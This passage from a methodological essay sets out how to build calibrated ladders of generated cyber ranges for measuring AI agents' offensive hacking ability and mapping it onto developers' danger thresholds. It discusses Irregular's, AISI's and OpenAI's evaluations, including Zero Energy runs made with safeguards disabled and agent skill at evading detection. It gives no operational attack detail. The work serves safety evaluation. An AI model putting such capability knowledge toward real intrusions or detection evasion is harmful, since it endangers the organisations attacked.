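The pilot is necessary because predictions made without runs are weak. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, the rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks absent from its training data. The additive model should predict difficulty better within a single generator, but the designer has to check that it does.

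The pilot needs about 60 siblings per rung, with each agent attempting each sibling once, according to the sample-size formula from the previous chapter. This gives an 80% chance of distinguishing a rung that an agent solves 62% of the time from one it solves 38% of the time, a gap of one log-odds unit. Five rungs and four agents would take 1,200 runs. If the siblings' difficulty has a standard deviation of one log-odds unit, the number of siblings needed per rung rises to about 80.

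The pilot can't precisely measure how hard the top rungs are, because every agent fails on them. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, drops any task with only successes or only failures before estimating difficulty. If an agent fails all 60 runs on a rung, its true success rate there is probably below 5%, but the rung could be slightly too hard for it or much too hard.

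The designer could instead run the pilot for that rung under easier conditions, such as telling the agents which vulnerabilities to attack, and then use the benefit of the same help on lower rungs to estimate how much difficulty to add back. On RangeBench, such help was worth about the same to every agent but seemed to matter more on longer paths, so the estimate would be rough.

A scenario that is much harder than predicted may be unsolvable or wrongly scored, and one that is much easier may be familiar to the agents or contain a shortcut. Test results don't reveal every fault. Westacott and colleagues removed one question because some of its versions had more than one correct answer, which they found only by reading all the versions. A range with an unplanned route to the target has the same kind of fault, and the designer may have to read the recorded runs to find it.

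Exam generators typically lose 10% to 30% of their questions at this stage, according to Sommer and Arendasy. A ladder's designer should report the loss, because it shows how reliable the generator is before anyone corrects its output. Moving scenarios between rungs after only a few runs is risky. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each sibling and attempts each one three times, it will fail all three on one sibling in eight, on average. Moving those siblings to a higher rung would make the pilot results look better sorted, but the agent would still solve them half the time in new runs.

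Testing on fresh scenarios reveals errors like this. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026) scores such tests from +1, when every question meant to be harder is harder, to −1, when the order is completely reversed. The designer should calculate this score separately for each agent, including at least one that was not in the pilot. Ge and colleagues held out agents as well as tasks when they tested their difficulty predictions, because a model can predict new tasks well and still fail on a new agent.

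### Predicted difficulty on real systems

Irregular has tested predictions of this kind on a large scale. Its *FrontierCyber* describes the benchmark behind the Easy, Medium and Hard results in the first chapter. The benchmark uses real phones, databases and other software. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and doesn't know in advance how an agent might reach the objective. It predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the code, the agent's starting access and the likely length of the attack. It then sorts the challenges into four bands and compares the predictions with the results.

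In Irregular's tests on 226 of these challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but this could be due to chance rather than the Hard ones being easier. Irregular gives no margins of error and doesn't report the size of each band, but there were only 226 challenges in total. Even if Medium and Hard had 113 each, leaving none for the other bands, a gap as large as GPT-6 Astra's nine points would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The real bands must be smaller, so chance is an even more plausible explanation.

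GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly equal results on the three lower bands are a bigger problem for the predictions. If difficulty follows a single scale, GPT-6 Astra's results imply that a model solving 14% of the Easy challenges should solve about 4% of the Medium ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%.

Bands that mix easy and hard challenges could produce this pattern. Suppose about 15% of the challenges in each of the three lower bands have a flaw that is simple to find. GPT-5.6 Sol might solve those and almost nothing else, while GPT-6 Astra also solves many of the others, especially in the Easy band. The types of system may also differ between bands. If most Easy challenges involved software libraries and most Hard ones involved phones, a model that had improved mainly at attacking libraries would gain most on Easy.

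The Elite band is in the right place for both models, but the number of challenges in it matters here too. No successes in 30 challenges would suggest a true success rate below about 10%. With only five challenges, a model with a true rate of 39% would still solve none of them 8% of the time. Models may also fail because some Elite systems have no flaw that leads to the objective. The designer of a generated ladder can rule out that explanation by validating an attack path in every scenario.

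Other results from the same tests suggest a single scale may not be enough. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved nine of the ten at least once. Irregular also ran 22 self-contained "atomic" challenges in three categories. The success rate rose from 94% to 100% in network attack simulation and from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation. In evasion, which tests whether a model can avoid security measures, it rose only from 51% to 52%.

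If a single ability determined all these results, the improvement on CyScenarioBench would have raised the evasion score to about 80%, but it stayed near 50%. Evasion may therefore be a separate ability that improved much less. But the category is probably small, so another possible explanation is that both models always solve about half of its challenges and never solve the rest. More evasion challenges of intermediate difficulty would help distinguish these explanations.

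Irregular's SOLVE+ system scores six capabilities separately, including one for avoiding detection. A designer could similarly generate two ladders, one based on path length and exploits and the other on detection settings, and report an agent's position on each. An agent that had improved only at long attacks would then move up only the first ladder.

### Human working time as an anchor

A scenario with a difficulty of 2 on an item response scale is harder than one with a difficulty of 1, but the scale doesn't measure how demanding either attack is. Timing human experts on a sample of scenarios from each rung could make the rungs easier to interpret. An evaluator could then report an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that the agent completes at a given success rate.

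Early estimates of cyber task horizons relied on limited human data. Peters's June 2025 study found a six-minute horizon at 50% success for the best models. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes that study's limits: the models had one attempt per task, many of the human times were estimated with AI help, and the long tasks all came from hacking competitions.

AISI has since timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained cyber challenges and uses expert estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend. They solved nearly all of the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, so the suite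 could no longer measure their horizons precisely. Even a ladder anchored to human time needs tasks harder than the best models can reliably solve.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten security professionals to estimate how long a task, in human working time, AI models can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this time horizon, at 50% success, was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget raised the horizon by about as much as ten months of progress. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget.

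Estimates of human time can change even when the task doesn't. The AI Security Institute estimated 14 expert hours for The Last Ones in its study of seven models, but 20 for the same range in its April results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) adds that a horizon depends on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. It recommends treating horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than universal measurements.

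Timing people on hundreds of generated ranges would be expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper method that infers difficulty from models' results and uses it to predict how long people would take. This could fill in times for ranges that no person has attempted, but the predictions couldn't independently confirm the ladder's spacing because they come from the same kind of results as the ladder.

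Better tools also change what people can do. In RAND's research, the harder hacking puzzles were very difficult for both novices and technical users, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve all of these puzzles with AI agents. Human solve times should therefore be reported with a date and a list of the tools the experts used.

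### Keeping the scale fixed

A designer who adds new rungs for stronger agents has to put them on the same scale as the old ones. Item response models have no natural zero, so analysts often set zero at the average ability of the agents tested. If the next group of agents is 1.5 units stronger on average, the same scenarios will appear 1.5 units easier. *Messier* warns that ability estimates are comparable only when the models being compared have enough tasks in common.

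Shared reference scenarios can provide this overlap. The designer keeps a few scenarios from each rung private and unchanged, and runs every new agent on them as well as on fresh ones. With R reference scenarios, the correction is

c = (1/R) × Σ(βᵣ,old − βᵣ,new),

where βᵣ,old and βᵣ,new are the difficulties of reference scenario r in the old and new fits. Adding c to all the new difficulties and abilities puts them on the old scale. If most of the references appear 1.5 units easier but one appears 3 units easier, its solution may have leaked, and the designer should leave it out of the calculation.

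Budgets and tools need similar care. On The Last Ones, with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute also found that increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved a given model's results by up to 59%. An evaluator who changed the model and the budget together could not have separated the two effects. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* has this problem because it follows a fixed set of tasks over 18 months while both the models and the scaffolds change. When a budget or scaffold has to change, the evaluator can run at least one agent on the reference scenarios with both the old and the new version.

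Generated ranges avoid one source of drift that affects FrontierCyber, because their software can stay the same for years. Real software changes as companies fix flaws, and a challenge becomes easier once someone publishes a flaw in it, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. Public knowledge of how to attack the software in a generated range may still grow.

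The correction can't detect a change that makes all the reference scenarios easier at once. If new agents have learned habits that work on every network from one generator, their higher scores will look like a general rise in ability. Using new networks from that generator doesn't prevent this, because they can differ from the old ones in ways that hardly matter. People who retake an identical exam improve by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.2 on an alternative version. But Sommer and Arendasy report that the gain is often almost as large when the alternative differs only in surface details. These gains don't seem to carry over to broader abilities.

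RangeBench, for example, draws on only five layouts and 213 exploits. Jiang and colleagues also collected 5,541 recorded attacks on these ranges, which they say could help train future agents. An agent trained on these recordings might do much better on new RangeFactory networks but only slightly better elsewhere.

To check for this, a designer could divide the layouts and exploits into a public set and a private set, and calibrate both with the same agents before releasing anything. If later agents improve by 2 log-odds units on new networks built from the public set and by 1 on new networks built from the private set, about half of the improvement on the public set comes from familiarity with it.

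Secrecy doesn't keep a ladder difficult forever. Irregular keeps its atomic challenges private, yet Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated its task evaluations, including those it rated hard. For CyScenarioBench, Irregular studies real incidents and builds new environments around them, which stops a model from remembering the scenario but not from mastering the techniques. If agents have mastered those techniques, the earlier, lower success rates are out of date and the higher ones reflect real progress. The designer then needs harder techniques for the next rungs, because new networks built from the old techniques would only add scenarios that the agents already solve.

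## Using a ladder to judge dangerous-capability thresholds

An agent's position on a ladder shows how it compares with other agents, but not whether it is dangerous. To judge that, an evaluator needs a cut-off, a position at which a developer or government would require extra safeguards. The large AI developers have written descriptions of such levels of ability, which they call capability thresholds, but someone still has to turn each description into a position on a ladder.

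### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds that call for safeguards, High and Critical. A model meets the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. A hardened target is one with strong defences.

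According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. A model meets the exploit condition if it can create zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model meets the attack condition if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

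Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could, without precautions, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists the cyber level as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means the help a model gives human attackers.

Unlike the other developers, Anthropic has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores the risk, since the Forum's table quotes its wording on the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic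 also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

| Threshold | What a generated network could test | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Complete attacks on networks with standard defences | Whether automation removes a bottleneck for real attackers |
| OpenAI Critical, exploit condition | Very little, if the generator installs known flaws | Zero-day exploits in many real systems |
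| OpenAI Critical, attack condition | Long attacks from a broad goal | Whether the strategy is new and the target is truly hardened |
| Google | What the agent can do alone | How much more harm people could do with its help |
| Anthropic's wording in the Forum's table | Long intrusions and how often monitors notice them | New exploits, malware and destructive effects |

Meta's first cyber threshold suits a range better than any of these. The Forum quotes it as "end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", and a designer could build such an environment almost exactly as described. Thresholds about uplift fit worst because the agent in a range works alone. To measure uplift, an evaluator would have to recruit people of limited skill and compare how far they get with and without the model.

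### How OpenAI reached its Critical finding

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet them. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

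Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's graded test of exploit development. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39% on the new version. That was still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and Astra found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test. In expert-led tests, it also discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

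All of this evidence concerns the exploit condition, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a cyber range. The evidence looks strong for the few systems the announcement describes, but the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI used its own judgement to generalise from a few systems to many.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and reached a more guarded conclusion. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of real targets, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. The two conclusions may not conflict, because developers and evaluators have no shared definition of a hardened target. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this and says the amount of evidence needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold is also unsettled. A ladder can't resolve either question, but its designer has to define "hardened" as a list of settings, which others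 can then dispute.

### From a rung to a cut-off

Suppose a threshold covers an agent that, given only a goal, can take over the network of a medium-sized company with good security. Each part of that description should determine a setting in the scenario. "Given only a goal" means the lowest information level, with no network map and no list of vulnerabilities. "Good security" means patched software, monitoring and a fixed response to alerts. Path length and network size should be based on real companies and incidents. If the rung is made harder with a hundred convincing decoys that real companies don't have, an agent could fail it and still be dangerous.

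The required success rate depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to break into one particular company may need an agent that succeeds half the time. A criminal who doesn't care which company falls victim needs much less. If an agent succeeds with probability p against each of k companies, independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a 5% success rate and 50 companies, this is 92%.

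The test budget should also match what an attacker could spend rather than what the evaluator finds convenient. Google tries to give models the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use with them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost $168, so evaluators who stopped every run at $10 would learn little about what a criminal could do with a few thousand dollars.

Exam boards have long had to set pass marks, and three of their methods would work for a ladder. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The average of the estimates is the pass mark. For a ladder, the panel would imagine an agent that only just meets the threshold. If the panel estimated its chances on five equal-sized rungs at 95%, 85%, 65%, 40% and 20%, the cut-off would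 be a 61% success rate across the ladder. These estimates can be poor, as they were for the kidney-stone question in the medical exams that Westacott and colleagues studied.

The bookmark method makes more use of the ladder. The panel looks through the scenarios in order of measured difficulty and stops at the hardest one that the borderline agent should solve at the required rate. If that scenario has difficulty β and the required rate is r, the cut-off ability is

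θ* = β + ln(r / (1 − r)).

For a required rate of 50%, the cut-off equals β. For 5%, it is 2.9 log-odds units lower, which is about three rungs on a ladder with one-unit steps. The panel's view of the attacker can therefore move the cut-off as much as its choice of scenario can.

In the contrasting-groups method, examiners compare the scores of people already known to be competent with those of people known not to be. Similarly, an evaluator could run GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a ladder and put the Critical cut-off somewhere between their scores. This bases the cut-off on a developer's real decision, but it carries over any mistake in that decision. The method can't be used until a first model has crossed the threshold.

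The last choice is how much confidence to demand. Suppose an agent fails all 12 of its runs on the cut-off rung. The highest success rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22.

An agent that succeeds more than one time in five could still fail twelve times in a row. To rule out a success rate of 10% or higher with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 29 straight failures. Ruling out 5% takes 59, and ruling out 1% takes 299. At $168 each, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, though failed runs may cost more than successful ones. The runs should also be on different networks, since any one network may lack the kind of weakness the agent is good at finding.

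### An earlier warning

If a developer first learns of a dangerous ability when a model crosses the cut-off, it has no time to prepare. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or change the alert threshold.

On a ladder, the evaluator can calculate the size of this safety margin. If the best agents gain half a log-odds unit per month, the developer tests monthly and new safeguards take three months, the warning should come at least 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2 units below the cut-off, which is two rungs if the rungs are one unit apart. If the cut-off is a 50% success rate on the fifth rung, the warning is a 50% success rate on the third. An agent at that warning level would succeed 12% of the time on the fifth rung, so the evaluator could in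 principle watch for the warning there, but each run would give less than half as much information.

Real progress is less smooth. On Irregular's Easy band, GPT-6 Astra was 2.3 units ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap large enough for one release to go from below the warning level to above the cut-off. OpenAI's warning came only 25 days before its finding. The warning was still useful, because the company strengthened its controls and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but 25 days would not have been enough for a developer that needed three months.

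### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the best recent example of a test with too few rungs around it. AISI built the range over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered corporate, management and research networks. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted weak route for the agents to find. They were given only their objective, administrative control of the research network's Windows systems.

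GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

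Several conditions made the range easier than a well-defended company, or at least different from one.

- The misconfigured router gave the agents an internal foothold that AISI hadn't intended. They had no login credentials, but they could skip the stage of breaking in from outside.
- No security team or AI defender was watching, so the results say nothing about whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access.
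- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly on virtual machines, and the software lacked the latest patches.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. That leaves fewer ways in, but also less to search.

AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This was the right choice for judging a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do if its safeguards failed. With the safeguards on, an evaluator would count refusals as failures and might underestimate the model's capability. But the results don't measure what a member of the public could do with the released version.

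AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, and Thesis9 reports that AISI is referring particularly to the attack condition. This is valuable because OpenAI's announcement concentrated on exploits. The support would be stronger if the models had started without a foothold, since an "end-to-end" attack normally includes gaining access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It also describes the results as a floor on the models' abilities, because the models might have done better with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide.

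### The missing rungs

AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference, and the results aren't enough to calculate one. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, while GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are compatible with a rate as low as 76%. Those rates are 2.4 log-odds units apart, but the real gap could be 3 units or 10, because a model can score zero whether it is slightly or far below the range's difficulty.

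The same problem appears at the top. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, so it had clearly improved in some way, but their success rates didn't show this because both were perfect. The Last Ones was more informative because the earlier version of Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version in 6 of 10.

A jump from none to all doesn't prove that the models' general ability jumped. If completing the range depended on a single discovery, a small improvement might have been enough to make that discovery reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, as AISI acknowledges. Easier variants of Zero Energy would help to separate these explanations. AISI could remove one defence at a time, supply a set of credentials or start the agent deeper inside the network, and find the point at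 which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds about half the time. If removing one defence is enough, the model was already close to completing the original range. For future models, AISI could make the range harder by turning the missing Windows protection back on, closing the unintended route and adding a defender.

With those easier variants, an evaluator might have noticed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol was one or two rungs short of solving Zero Energy. Zero Energy alone could not show this, because every model scored zero on it until one succeeded every time.

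### Generated ladders or hardened targets

Supporters of generated ladders can point out that AISI spent five months on one network, while RangeFactory checked each candidate in about 16 minutes on average. A generator can supply 59 different networks for one rung, with more rungs on either side, and can replace them when solutions leak. Every scenario has a confirmed route to the target, so failure means that the agent fell short. Another laboratory can repeat the test on new scenarios of the same measured difficulty. Early warning requires this kind of repeatable testing, because the evaluator has to notice an agent's success rate rising from 10% to 30% well before it reaches the cut-off.

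The confirmed route is also an argument for using hardened or real targets. RangeFactory keeps only ranges that an agent has already completed, while OpenAI's attack condition requires a novel strategy. An agent could climb the whole ladder by recognising known flaws and applying known exploits. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39% on the recent flaws, which suggests that familiar material can be much easier, though the new flaws may also have been harder. AISI saw original research only when it stopped planting routes. A planted weakness is also a poor test of whether an agent can overcome defences that resist it, because the designer has decided in advance that the defences will fail at that point.

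Hardened targets are the stricter test in some respects, but not all. Success against one is strong evidence of capability, but failure is ambiguous because the target may have no usable weakness. Some hardened targets take months to build, others change whenever their makers release a patch, and neither kind comes with a measured difficulty.

The generated ladder is better suited to deciding when a model needs a full assessment, and hardened ranges and real software to deciding whether it has crossed a threshold whose definition includes novelty or hardened targets. For thresholds closer to OpenAI's High or Meta's, a generated rung with realistic defences could provide more of the evidence. Running the same models on both kinds of test would show whether a model's position on the ladder predicts success on hardened targets. So far, very few models have succeeded on any hardened target, which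 makes that relationship hard to estimate.

### False reassurance and false alarm

Suppose a panel decides that a 20% success rate on some rung is dangerous, and the evaluator clears an agent only if its runs rule out that rate at 95% confidence. An agent whose true rate is exactly 20% then has at most a 5% chance of being cleared, but some safer agents will also fail to be cleared. The table gives the chance that an agent whose true rate is 10% fails, with every run on a different network.

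| Runs | Most successes allowed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Clearance is impossible | 100% |
| 50 | 5 | 38% |
| 100 | 13 | 12% |
| 200 | 30 | 1% |

More runs reduce false alarms without making the test less cautious, so it helps if scenarios are cheap to run. But more runs can't correct a rung that leaves out part of the threat. An agent might fail on 200 generated networks because of a convincing decoy that no real company uses, and the narrow margin of error would make people more confident in the wrong conclusion that the agent is below the threshold.

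How cautious to be depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs A, a developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed exceeds

A / (A + M).

If missing the danger is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, a delay is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. A ladder can help estimate that probability, but weighing the harms is a judgement about society, and a developer bears most of the harm from a delay while other people bear most of the harm from an attack.

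False alarms also harm the public, because restricting a model that can't do much harm takes a useful tool away from people doing legitimate work. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some of this work, including network defense. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards to the copies later, so it has reason to use a lower cut-off than one that keeps control of its model.

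Less disruptive responses can also have lower cut-offs. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC warned that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It still told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch the rest within hours, partly because it expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. If the alarm is false, those organisations will have done some maintenance earlier than necessary. Withholding a model from everyone on the same evidence would be much more disruptive, so it should require a higher rung or a success on a hardened target.
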